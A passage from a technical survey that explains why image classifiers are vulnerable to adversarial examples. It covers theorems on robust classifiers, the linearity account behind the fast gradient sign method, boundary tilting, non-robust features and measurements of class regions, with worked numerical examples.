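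The proof constructs the classifier by expanding each Sₖ by ε, removing any part that overlaps another expanded set, and labeling the remainder k. Inputs outside these regions can have any label. If a member of class k lies in Sₖ and more than 2ε from every other set, then after a change of length ε it is still within ε of Sₖ and more than ε from the other sets, so it keeps the label k. This argument covers all of class k except at most δ that lies outside Sₖ and at most γ that lies within 2ε of another set.

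Both conditions hold in a simple example with images of 28 by 28 pixels. In "dark" images, each of the 784 values is drawn independently and uniformly between 0.2 and 0.4. In "light" images, the range is 0.6 to 0.8. Each class fills 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of the cube, about one part in 10⁵⁴⁸, so both are localised. The closest dark and light images differ by 0.2 in every value, which is an ℓ2 distance of 0.2 × √784 = 5.6. With 2ε just below 5.6, δ and γ are both zero, so some classifier makes no errors under changes of ℓ2 size just below 2.8.

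One such classifier compares an image's average brightness with 0.5. An ℓ2 change of 2.8 shifts the average by at most 2.8/√784 = 0.1, and no dark image has an average above 0.4, so the change cannot push a dark image past 0.5. This is consistent with the cube theorem, because the density U is 5⁷⁸⁴ and the theorem therefore guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 20. For comparison, the cube's longest diagonal is 28.

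The theorems about imperfect classifiers still apply, because measure concentrates within each class. Suppose a different classifier mislabels 1% of dark images. The isoperimetric inequality for the cube, scaled down to sides of 0.2, implies that at least 99% of dark images lie within an ℓ2 distance of 0.37 of a mislabeled one. That distance is a root-mean-square change of about 3 grey levels per value, whereas the brightness rule withstands a change of 25 grey levels. So the same data can have a perfectly robust classifier and many accurate classifiers that are fragile almost everywhere.

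A robust classifier can exist even when the classes touch, as long as few of their members lie near the border. Pal and colleagues place one class in a small cap on a sphere, within 0.1 radians of a fixed point, with every angle from that point up to 0.1 equally likely. A second class, equally common, is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of the first class is unbounded at the fixed point, so the sphere theorem guarantees nothing about that class. In high dimensions, a flat boundary at the edge of the cap has an error rate of only about 5% when inputs can move by up to 0.01 along the surface. Nearly all of these errors come from the tenth of the first class closest to the edge.

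Pal and colleagues argue that separation is a mild condition for real photographs, because an ℓ2 change of 0.1 is unlikely to turn a clear picture of a dog into a picture of a cat, and because people's own judgments resist small changes. They also applied their theorem to the CIFAR-10 test images. They ranked the images by distance to the nearest other image, kept the most isolated ones and measured the smallest remaining gap. For each number of images kept, the theorem guarantees that some classifier achieves a corresponding level of robust accuracy on this test set. This is weak evidence about images in general, because any finite collection of distinct images has gaps, and unseen images may fall into them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that checking strong localisation for natural images is generally intractable.

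### How far robustness moves the boundary when classes overlap

The theorem of Pal and colleagues is most useful when classes barely overlap. In other tasks, some inputs are ambiguous, and even the Bayes-optimal classifier makes errors. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, asked how far the best boundary between two classes moves when an attacker can change each input by up to ε. They allowed the classifier to use regions of any shape.

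Let A₀ be the region that the Bayes-optimal classifier assigns to one class, and A_ε a region that gives the lowest error rate under attack. Morris and colleagues measured the difference between them by the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point in either region lies from the other region. Within any bounded part of the space, this distance is at most C·ε if the Bayes-optimal boundary is smooth, and at most C·√ε if it has corners. Both bounds assume that inputs become less ambiguous away from the boundary, with the difference between the two class densities growing at least in proportion to the distance from it.

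The bean-sorting machine can illustrate the smooth case if it measures only length. Suppose variety A averages 11 mm with a standard deviation of 1 mm, variety B averages 15 mm with a standard deviation of 2 mm, and both are equally common. The Bayes-optimal cut-off between the two averages is 12.66 mm. If a supplier can change each length by up to 0.1 mm, the best cut-off is where the density of A 0.1 mm below it equals the density of B 0.1 mm above it. This is at 12.71 mm, only 0.05 mm higher than before.

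Earlier researchers constructed tasks in which no linear classifier can be both accurate and robust. The result of Morris and colleagues supports the view that such conflicts arise because the classifiers are too simple. But many inputs can be vulnerable even when an attacker barely changes which boundary is best. When the two classes fill opposite halves of a high-dimensional sphere, the equator is the best boundary with or without an attacker, yet nearly every input lies close to it.

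In the smooth case, the constant C grows in proportion to the dimension if the other properties of the data stay fixed, so the bound may be loose for an image with 150,528 values. The version for finite data requires far more examples than anyone could collect. Ignoring constants, the number ranges from about ε^(−1.5d) to ε^(−3d) in d dimensions, depending on the smoothness of the boundary and how the proof handles it. With ε = 0.1 and only ten dimensions, that is between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ examples. Morris and colleagues expect that fewer than the proof requires would be enough, but their rough estimate of the ideal number also grows exponentially with dimension.

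### Whether training finds the robust boundary

The concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues show that whether a robust classifier exists is a separate question from whether training finds one. The two spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, satisfy the conditions of Pal and colleagues because they have no volume in the 500-dimensional space around them. No change shorter than 0.15 can move a point on either sphere across the boundary midway between them.

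A simple network whose units square their inputs can represent this boundary. After a rotation of the axes, the decision boundary of this quadratic network is an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where z₁ to z₅₀₀ are the coordinates of the input and training determines the coefficients. The network makes no errors on the inner sphere if no coefficient is above 1, and none on the outer sphere if no coefficient is below 1/1.3², or about 0.59. A single coefficient outside this range is enough to create errors.

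When Gilmer and colleagues trained the network on a continuous supply of new points, all 500 coefficients ended up in the right range. When they trained it on a fixed set of one million points, it made no errors on 20 million new points, but most of its coefficients were wrong. The paper's main text gives 325 wrong coefficients and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰ for this case, while a figure caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹. These appear to be separate runs. The caption's figures are probably from the older one, because Zhang's slides *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), which cover an earlier version of the paper, give only those. Both error rates rely on a bell-curve approximation, which can be wrong by many orders of magnitude for such rare events.

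Many coefficients can therefore be wrong without causing noticeable errors, because their effects average out. If the first half are 1.10 and the rest are 0.49, every coefficient is out of range, but their average is about 0.80, near the middle of the range. The network mislabels a point on the inner sphere only if the first half of the coordinates accounts for more than 84% of its squared length. This share is about 50% for a random point, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so the network mislabels fewer than one point in 10³⁰. An attacker can raise the share to 84% by moving a typical point a distance of only 0.37.

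Training can even spoil a perfect boundary. Gilmer and colleagues started the quadratic network with all its coefficients in the right range and continued training. The average loss, the quantity that training minimises, kept falling on test data. But coefficients drifted out of range, and after 1,000 steps the attack found adversarial examples again. The loss falls when the network becomes more confident about typical points, and errors this rare hardly affect it.

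The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that a person would not need a million examples to notice that every point lies exactly 1 or 1.3 from the centre. Other learning methods can make better use of this structure. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes one that uses half of the training points to construct a robust feature and the other half to train a linear classifier on it. According to its analysis, a modest amount of data from the concentric spheres is enough to train a classifier that makes almost no errors, even under attack.

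Pal and colleagues also built a classifier for data that lie close to a few flat, low-dimensional surfaces. It reconstructs an image from a small number of training images and returns the most common label among them. On MNIST, with 10,000 training images, it was about 97% accurate. Its answer provably stays the same throughout a many-sided region around each image. They also attacked randomised smoothing, a standard method that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, using only changes within those regions. With images scaled to length 1, changes of about 0.4 reduced smoothing's accuracy to below chance. This comparison favours their own classifier, because its answer cannot change within those regions.

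Pal and colleagues' general theorem proves that a robust classifier exists for any strongly localised distribution, but it gives no practical way to find one when the sets Sₖ are unknown. They suggest that the sets of dog and cat pictures may be so complex that finding an accurate boundary between them is computationally hard. On this view, current networks learn an approximation that is good enough for ordinary test images but too rough to withstand an attack.

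## The case that networks add up many small changes in the input

An image classifier can fail when each value in an image changes by one grey level, yet recognise the same image under noise so strong that people struggle to make it out. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed both facts to the largely linear way networks respond to their inputs. In a linear response, each pixel contributes separately to the score, so an attacker can choose thousands of tiny changes that all push the score the same way, whereas random changes mostly cancel out. An attacker can also use this explanation to work out which change to make, which the theorems about spheres and cubes leave open.

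### How thousands of tiny changes move a score

A linear classifier multiplies each of the n input values by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. An attacker who can change each value by at most ε raises the total most by adding ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every value with a negative one. The total then rises by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights.

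A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the usual ℓ∞ budget lets an attacker change each by up to 8/255. If a linear classifier's weights all have the same size and an ℓ2 norm of 1, each weight has size 1/√3,072, or about 0.018, so changing one value by the full budget moves the score by only 0.000566. Changing all 3,072 values to push the score in the same direction moves it by 1.74. If the attacker instead chooses each sign at random, the total change has a standard deviation of 0.031. The ratio of 1.74 to this standard deviation is √n, where n is the number of values, so it is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet image with 150,528 values.

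Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough. Designers favour units that respond in straight lines over wide ranges because such networks are easier to train. If a network is nearly linear around an image, an attacker can treat it as a linear classifier whose weights are the gradient, the list of rates at which the training loss rises as each input value rises. The resulting attack, the fast gradient sign method, changes the image x by

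η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)),

where J is the loss, θ stands for the network's parameters and y is the correct label. It takes one gradient calculation and one step. For a linear classifier with two classes, no other change within the same ℓ∞ budget does more damage.

This single step, with a budget of 0.25, gave a linear classifier an error rate of 99.9% on MNIST. A network of maxout units, each of which outputs the largest of several linear functions, mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A budget of 0.25 is large, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the digits. A similar network had an error rate of 87.15% on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.1 on rescaled values.

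The linear account could also explain why changes made for one network often fool another. If networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, shifting an input in a direction that misleads one should also mislead the others. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits for a maxout network and gave them to a linear classifier. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, whose score falls with distance from a stored template, gave the same wrong answer as the maxout network only 54.3% of the time when both were wrong. An average of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1% of digits altered to fool the whole group.

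### Why random noise rarely finds the boundary

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Fundamental limits on adversarial robustness*, proved that the factor √n holds for every linear classifier. They compared the average distance to the boundary with the length random noise must have to change the label with a small fixed probability. For a probability of 1%, the noise must be between 0.31√n and 1.07√n times as long as that distance. A calculation with the normal distribution for a single flat boundary gives √n/2.33, which is 24 times for a CIFAR-10 image and 167 times for an ImageNet image.

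They also showed that when two classes are equally common and a linear classifier's boundary passes through the origin, the average distance from an input to the boundary is at most half the distance between the class averages plus a term proportional to the error rate. An accurate linear classifier is therefore fragile whenever the class averages are close together.

Fawzi and colleagues used square images that each contain one bright line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also slightly brighter in the first class and slightly darker in the second. A linear classifier can sort the images perfectly by total brightness, but it cannot detect the direction of the line. If the images are 50 by 50 pixels and the brightness shift is 0.002 per pixel, about half a grey level, the classifier's boundary lies at an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 from every image. No other error-free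 linear classifier has a larger average distance. Random noise needs an ℓ2 length of about 2.1 to change the label 1% of the time. A classifier that multiplies pairs of pixels can detect the direction, at least in the 2 by 2 images they analysed, and fooling it requires a visible change to the line. They concluded that the fragility comes from classifiers that are too inflexible for their task.

Kůrková's February 2026 bound extends the random-noise result to deep ReLU networks, whose units output zero when their total input is negative. Random noise of length r crosses a single flat boundary at distance a with probability below exp(−a²n/(2r²)). A network with N units can have exponentially many flat-sided cells, but each cell has at most N walls, however the units are arranged in layers. The probability that the noise leaves a cell is therefore below N exp(−a²n/(2r²)), where a is now the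 distance to the nearest wall.

The number of units has little effect on this bound because the exponential shrinks quickly as the dimension grows. With a million units, the bound becomes informative once the nearest wall is farther away than 9.5% of the noise length in 3,072 dimensions, or 1.4% in 150,528. However, the walls include every place where a unit switches on or off. In a large network, one of them may be very close to an image even when the decision boundary is not, and the bound is then uninformative. Kůrková adds that the proof does not apply to convolutional networks.

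These results concern noise of a fixed total length. If the noise instead has a fixed size per value, its length grows with √n and extra dimensions give no protection. Suppose an image lies 0.25 from a flat boundary, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, is added to every value. The noise changes the label about 0.6% of the time, whether the image has 3,072 values or 150,528. In 3,072 dimensions, a deliberately chosen change of little more than one grey level per value is enough to change the label.

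### Accuracy, stability and vulnerability in one model

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, constructed a model in which a classifier is accurate, resists random noise and is easy to attack, all with high probability. The model has two equally common classes. Each class lies in its own ball of radius 1, and the centres of the balls are 2a apart. The density of each class is at most A times that of a uniform distribution over its ball. The classifier separates the classes with a flat boundary midway between the centres.

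For small a, the balls overlap almost completely. But because of concentration of measure, nearly all of each ball's volume lies close to the flat slice through its centre, and so at a distance of about a from the boundary. The table gives the three main bounds, with values for n = 3,072, a = 0.1 and A = 1.

| Property | Bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | At least 1 − ½A(1 − a²)^(n/2) | 99.99999% |
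| Vulnerable to a chosen change of length ε | At least 1 − ½A(1 − (ε − a)²)^(n/2) | 99.99999% for ε = 0.2 |
| Mislabelled after a random change of length up to r | At most A(1 − (a/(1 + r))²)^(n/2) | 2.1% for r = 1 |

In this example, a random change five times as long as the deliberately chosen one succeeds at most 2.1% of the time. The attack is also easy to build, because the gradient of any standard loss points straight across the boundary. A change that pushes one point well past the boundary does the same to nearly every other point in its class.

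The condition on A limits what the model can explain. If a class is localised, its density grows exponentially with the dimension, and the bounds can become vacuous. Growth of only 1% per dimension removes the guarantee of vulnerability unless ε exceeds a by about 0.14. Sutton and colleagues also proved a version without any condition on the data, for boundaries that are moderately distorted flat surfaces. Its bounds depend on how much of the data lies near that surface, which the theorem assumes rather than derives.

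A gap between the data and the boundary helps to hide the problem from random testing. In a variant of the model without this gap, each class fills half of a single ball and the halves meet along their flat faces. Typical points then lie only about 1/√n from the boundary, and random noise moves them towards or away from it by a similar amount. Sutton and colleagues proved that the chance that this noise changes a point's label stays above a positive constant as the dimension grows. For noise a tenth as long as the ball's radius, the chance is about 3%. Random testing would quickly reveal this classifier's errors, but it would miss those of a classifier with a small fixed margin.

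They then tested trained networks by moving each correctly labelled image along the gradient until the label changed, and recorded the length of the change. Next they tried 2,000 random changes of lengths up to a fixed multiple of the recorded one. For the three smaller collections, each network distinguished between two classes, and the figures are medians over several pairs of classes. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

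| Test images | Vulnerable to the gradient attack | Of these, mislabelled at least once with noise up to 5 times as long | With noise up to 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.01% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 77.00% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 network | 94.2% | Not measured | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 network | 97.07% | Not measured | 1.4% |

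The ImageNet networks, which had the largest inputs, were the least affected by long random changes, as the theory predicts. But random noise caused more failures than it would if the boundary were flat and at the recorded distance. For CIFAR-10 and noise ten times as long as that distance, the bound for a flat boundary implies that fewer than 0.02% of images should fail even once in 2,000 trials, but 40.57% did. The boundary may bend towards the image, or the attack may have overestimated the distance because it searched in only one direction. If the true distance were about three-fifths of the recorded one, about half of the images would fail at least once with a flat boundary.

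Training on noisy images does not solve the problem. Sutton and colleagues found that it greatly reduced the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 networks and did little to make them less vulnerable. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks with noise of up to 0.25 per pixel, and the one-step attack still produced error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%. Random noise seldom points in a harmful direction, so noisy training images include few of the examples that a network needs to learn from.

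### Why a single gradient step is enough

The isoperimetric theorems show that a boundary lies near most inputs, but an attacker might still need an impractically long search to reach it. Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, explain why the search is so short for networks with random weights. Their simplest case is a network with one hidden layer of m units,

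f(x) = Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x),

where σ is the response of a unit and the label is the sign of f(x). The weights wᵢ and aᵢ are independent bell-curve values, scaled so that f(x) is typically about 1 in size for an input of length √n.

The attacker takes one step of size s along the gradient, in the direction that moves f towards zero. The gradient's length also stays near a constant as n grows, so a step of constant length changes f by a constant amount, comparable to f itself. The input has length √n, so the step is about 1/√n of the input's length, or roughly 1.8% for 3,072 values and 0.26% for 150,528. Montanari and Wu proved that the label changes with probability approaching 1 as n and m grow, provided that s also grows, however slowly.

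The proof is difficult because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the network. Montanari and Wu split the weights into the part that acts on x and the part perpendicular to x. The outputs of the hidden units at x depend only on the first part, so the second remains random even when those outputs are known. The gradient is therefore close to a random direction perpendicular to x, and f stays approximately linear along it, though f need not be linear in every direction around x. Earlier proofs required the number of units to grow more slowly than exponentially with the dimension. This one has no such limit, and it covers a wide range of activation functions as well as networks with several layers.

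The theorem shows that one-step attacks can work without any flaw in the training data, but it covers only networks with random weights, which are untrained and produce meaningless labels. Montanari and Wu cite a separate proof that trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units are fragile. That proof applies when the number of training examples is below about √n, where n is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, the limit would be about 55 images.

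### Why the gap does not measure fragility

A classifier can be far more sensitive to chosen changes than to random ones and still be robust. The rule that separates dark from light images by average brightness is linear, with equal weights on all 784 values, so a chosen change moves its score 28 times as far as a change with random signs. But changing each value by 8/255 shifts the average by only 0.031, and no image has an average within 0.1 of the threshold, so the rule makes no errors under changes of this size.

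Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, make the general point that even an ideal classifier withstands much larger random changes than deliberately chosen ones. This difference therefore cannot explain why networks are fragile, so they compare the worst case for a network with the worst case for the best possible classifier.

The first example from Gao and colleagues has n training points in n dimensions, each with its own label and with coordinates drawn from a standard bell curve. Any two points are about √(2n) apart, so the ideal classifier, which returns the label of the nearest training point, withstands any change shorter than about √(n/2), or 39 when n is 3,072. Suppose instead that a linear network outputs exactly 1 for a point's own class and 0 for every other class. Its weights for that class must be perpendicular to the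 other n − 1 training points, which leaves a single direction. For the same n, the point is about 55 long, but its component in that direction is typically only about 0.8. Gao and colleagues proved that a change of constant length, less than 3 on average by their formula, can alter the label. The network's robustness relative to the ideal classifier therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

They call this feature compression, because the network uses only a small part of the difference between the classes. A second theorem gives the same scaling for 2ⁿ data points in two classes, again with a linear network that fits the labels exactly. For nonlinear networks, let θ be the angle between the direction in which the score changes fastest and the direction from an image to the nearest member of another class. If the size of the score's gradient stays roughly constant, an attack needs only a fraction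 |cos θ| of the change that would fool the ideal classifier. For two unrelated directions, this fraction is again about 1/√n.

Trained networks were less fragile than 1/√n would imply. Gao and colleagues paired each of four ImageNet photographs of English springers with the closest photograph of an Afghan hound. The network switched its answer to Afghan hound after a change equal to 6% to 8% of half the distance between the two photographs, whereas 1/√n would be well below 1%. Predictions based on the angles along the path between each pair ranged from 3% to 8%, and two of the four were close to the measured values. In five MNIST tests that compared a 7 with a copy partly erased to look like a 1, the fraction ranged from 25% to 82%, and four predictions came within nine percentage points of the measured values.

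These tests are small, and their benchmark is questionable for photographs. They use half the distance to the nearest picture of another breed, which is right only if the ideal classifier compares images pixel by pixel, and that is a poor way to recognise dogs. The experiments still support the narrower claim that a network is fragile when its gradient points away from the differences that separate the classes.

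### What adversarial training does to the linear account

Nearly linear parts do not by themselves make a network fragile, because a network built from the same parts can be trained to resist attacks better. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on clean digits and on digits altered by the one-step attack, weighting both equally. Its error rate under that attack was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for the ordinary network. The new network was larger, with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, which may explain part of the gain, and it was tested on the same attack used in training. But Paiton and colleagues later measured a similar difference on CIFAR-10, where an adversarially trained network kept most of its accuracy at an ℓ2 distance that left their standard network with almost none.

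The formula for a linear classifier shows what such training can change. Let y be +1 or −1 for the two classes, and let ‖w‖₁ be the sum of the sizes of the weights. The worst change lowers the correct class's lead, y(w·x + b), by ε‖w‖₁. Adversarial training therefore minimises the average of

ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))),

which favours weights with a small total size relative to the lead they produce. Weights spread evenly over 3,072 values are the worst case for a given length. If the same length is spread over only 100 values, the total size falls from 55 to 10, and a change of 8/255 moves the score by 0.31 instead of 1.74. Goodfellow and colleagues observed a similar shift in the maxout network, whose weights became more localised after adversarial training.

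A network with a hidden layer can keep its output nearly constant around each training image and still give different images different labels. A linear classifier can do this only to a limited extent, as the images of lines show. Near-linearity explains why one gradient step so often causes errors in ordinary networks and random noise does not, but the distance to the boundary depends on the weights that training selects. Ordinary training does not specifically favour robust weights, and may favour weights that rely on faint patterns that predict the label but that a small change can reverse.

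## The case that networks learn class regions that are too large

A classifier gives a label to every possible input, but its training images occupy almost none of the input space. Ordinary training rewards correct labels on those images and hardly constrains the labels of anything unlike them, such as random noise or a photograph overlaid with a faint artificial pattern. Several explanations of adversarial examples start from this lack of constraint. In the most recent, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue that a network gives each class a region so large that it passes close to every image.

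### Boundaries that run close to the data

A boundary can move much closer to the data while changing few labels. Suppose that images vary widely in one direction of the input space, which separates the classes, and a thousand times less in a second direction, such as the strength of a faint texture. A flat boundary at right angles to the first direction lies far from most images. If it turns towards the second direction it comes closer to them, but nearly every image stays on the same side, because the images hardly spread that way. Tanay and Griffin called this boundary tilting. For data that follow bell curves, turning the boundary from an angle θ₁ to an angle θ₂ changes a share

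(1/π)·[arctan(s·tan θ₂) − arctan(s·tan θ₁)]

of the labels, where s is the ratio of the two standard deviations, here 0.001. Turning it from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical image. At 89° it is more than 50 times closer, and 1.8% of the labels have changed.

Tanay and Griffin found that linear classifiers tilt strongly when they overfit their training data. They also found that regularisation, a penalty that favours simpler boundaries, keeps the tilt small. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that their mathematical analysis covers only the linear case.

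In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), Khoury and Hadfield-Menell analyzed the data instead of the decision boundary. They assumed that each class lies on a k-dimensional curved surface in d-dimensional space, and called the difference d − k the codimension. To withstand changes of length up to ε, a classifier must be right throughout a tube of radius ε around the surface. The tube has all d dimensions even when the surface has very few, so a classifier can label the whole surface correctly and still be wrong in most of the tube.

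Adversarial training fills in only a little of the tube, because it teaches the network the right label within a ball around each training image. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell bounded the share of the tube that these balls cover. For a flat surface with training images on a grid just dense enough for the balls to cover the surface itself, the share is at most about

(πk/(2(d − k)))^(k/2).

With d = 3,072, as in CIFAR-10, this is 0.1% for a two-dimensional surface and about one part in 10²⁰ for a 20-dimensional one. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image also labels points far out in the tube correctly, so the data do not make this failure inevitable. On two parallel flat surfaces of dimension k, guaranteeing the same robustness with balls takes at least 2^(k/2) times as many training images, or 1,024 times when k is 20. How a network labels the rest of the tube therefore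 depends on how it extends labels beyond its examples.

### Faint patterns that predict the label

However, the labels away from the data are not entirely arbitrary. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that networks rely on patterns that predict the class but are too faint for people to notice. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. In the images of bright lines that Fawzi and colleagues used, total brightness is a non-robust feature and the direction of the line is a robust one.

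Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by relabelling a training set.

1. They took each training image and picked a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that sent every image of one class to the same other class.
2. They changed the image slightly, so that a standard network assigned it to the target class.
3. They labelled the changed image with the target class, which looks like a mistake to a person.
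4. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

The new network classified the ordinary images with good accuracy. It cannot have learned to do this from anything visible in its training images, since a picture that still looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". Under the fixed rule, the visible features were even consistently matched with the wrong class. If adversarial changes were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new network would have learned nothing useful from them.

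They also built training images that kept only the features an adversarially trained network used, and ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust network. The fragility therefore depends on the patterns in the data as well as the training method.

But some adversarial examples do not work this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a new network learns nothing that carries over to ordinary images, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and separates them from examples that use non-robust features. The relabelling experiment shows that some adversarial changes carry real information about the classes, but others may exploit the arbitrary labels that a network assigns to inputs away from the data.

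### Measuring a perceptual manifold

Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure how much of the input space a network assigns to each class. They defined the perceptual manifold of a class c as the set of all images x, with pixel values between 0 and 1, for which the network's confidence p(c | x) is above a threshold, usually 0.9. To sample from it, they started with an image whose pixel values were drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. They then changed the image in small steps that raised the network's confidence in c, reset any value that left the permitted range, and stopped once the confidence passed the threshold.

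They estimated the dimension of the resulting collection of images in two ways. The first, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the collection along its main perpendicular directions:

(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ².

Two directions with equal variance give a ratio of 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give only 1.2, because one direction has most of the variance. The second measure divides the distance from each sample to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. In d dimensions, this quotient exceeds m with probability m^(−d). It is above 1.1 for 83% of points in two dimensions but for only 15% in 20 dimensions, so we can estimate d from the observed quotients. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with d, and for large regions the method gives only a lower limit.

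The table compares natural images with the perceptual manifolds of several networks. CLIP is a model that scores how well an image matches a text.

| Collection | Values per image | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural CIFAR-10 images of one class | 3,072 | About 10 | About 20 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | About 3,060 | At least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | About 250 | At least 150 |
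| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | At least 412 |
| Natural photographs of one kind of scene | 150,528 | About 20 | About 45 |
| CLIP, scenes such as "a photo of a bedroom" | 150,528 | Over 135,000 | At least 3,450 |
| Standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | Over 130,000 | Not measured |

Since volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues concluded that networks confidently put exponentially many images in a class where people would not put them. They call this exponential misalignment. The samples from standard networks look like noise to people, although the networks are at least 90% confident that they show, for example, a cat.

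They use natural images as a stand-in for what people would confidently recognise. This is too narrow, because people also recognise a cat in a slightly noisy photograph. A person's cat region therefore has all 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense, like the tube of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell. But this hardly affects the participation ratio. If natural images have a ratio of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.25 per value, adding independent noise of 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, to every value raises the ratio only to about 13, which is still far below 3,060.

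The CLIP figures are harder to interpret. CLIP gives no confidence for a single text, so Salvatore and colleagues used an image-text match score with a threshold of 0.6. Natural photographs typically score only about 0.3 against simple descriptions of their content, and noise scores about 0.25. The measured region therefore leaves out most of the photographs that fit the text. The region for a meaningless string of letters had about the same dimension as the regions for real scenes. This could mean that CLIP matches as large a region to nonsense as to real scenes, or that the measurement depends little on the text.

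### From a large region to a nearby boundary

A large region matters for robustness only if it comes close to images of other classes. Salvatore and colleagues illustrated the connection with a perceptual manifold in the form of a filled ellipsoid that has d dimensions, lies in a D-dimensional space and has its centre at a random point of the unit cube. The average squared distance from a random image to this ellipsoid is approximately

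(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of its radii. The mean squared difference between two random values from 0 to 1 is 1/6, so each of the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds 1/6. Along the other d directions, the image is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part of this distance that lies outside the ellipsoid counts.

With 3,072 dimensions and radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all of them. (The formula gives about 11 in the second case because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, ignoring its short axes.) A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows a change with an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74. So the model explains why a region with more dimensions is closer, but not why an invisible change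 can reach it.

The dimension d also has no effect when R is close to zero. The formula then gives D/6, or 512, for every d, so a tiny ball with 3,072 dimensions is as far from a random image as a single point is.

A class region can even be huge without making the classifier fragile. The brightness rule that separates dark from light images gives each class half of the 784-dimensional cube, a region whose participation ratio is close to 784. Yet no ℓ2 change shorter than 2.8 alters its classification of these images, even if every image is evenly grey and each class therefore has a single dimension. Random noise has an average brightness very close to 0.5, so it lies near both regions, while the grey images are far from the wrong one. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that robustness is impossible unless networks learn regions with about as few dimensions as natural images have. This example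 shows that the claim isn't true in general, though it may still hold for photographs.

For photographs, their evidence comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks on the RobustBench leaderboard. Networks with higher robust accuracy had perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions, and noise images had to be moved farther to reach them. The squared distance rose from near zero for the least robust networks to about 600 for those whose manifolds had the fewest dimensions. Distances from natural images were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern. ImageNet networks showed similar trends.

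The samples changed in appearance too. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the horse, dog and deer classes had participation ratios between 80 and 140, and some of their samples were recognisable as animals. But robustness and participation ratio are only loosely related. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy still had a ratio of 3,016 for frogs and 1,397 for dogs, and all its samples looked like noise. By this measure, at least one of its regions was almost as large as those of a standard network, even though the network was considerably more robust.

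### How much the method itself contributes

The sampling procedure starts from noise and stops at the first image that passes the threshold. In a standard network the image barely changes before this happens, so the samples are nearly the same as the starting images. For N samples of pure noise in D dimensions, the estimated participation ratio is about D/(1 + D/N). With a million samples, this is 3,063 in 3,072 dimensions and about 130,800 in 150,528. The values reported for standard networks and for CLIP at full size are within a few per cent of these estimates for pure noise.

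The finding that still stands is that a tiny change to almost any noise image leads to a confident "cat", and the same is true of every other class. The class regions therefore come close to nearly every point of the noise, but the figure of 3,060 adds little evidence for this. Distance and dimension are also not independent evidence, because samples that hardly move keep the dimension of the noise, while samples that move far can lose it. This dependence on the starting noise affects the most robust networks less. Their samples moved a squared distance of about 600, more than the 512 that separates two unrelated noise images, so the starting noise alone cannot explain their ratio of 250.

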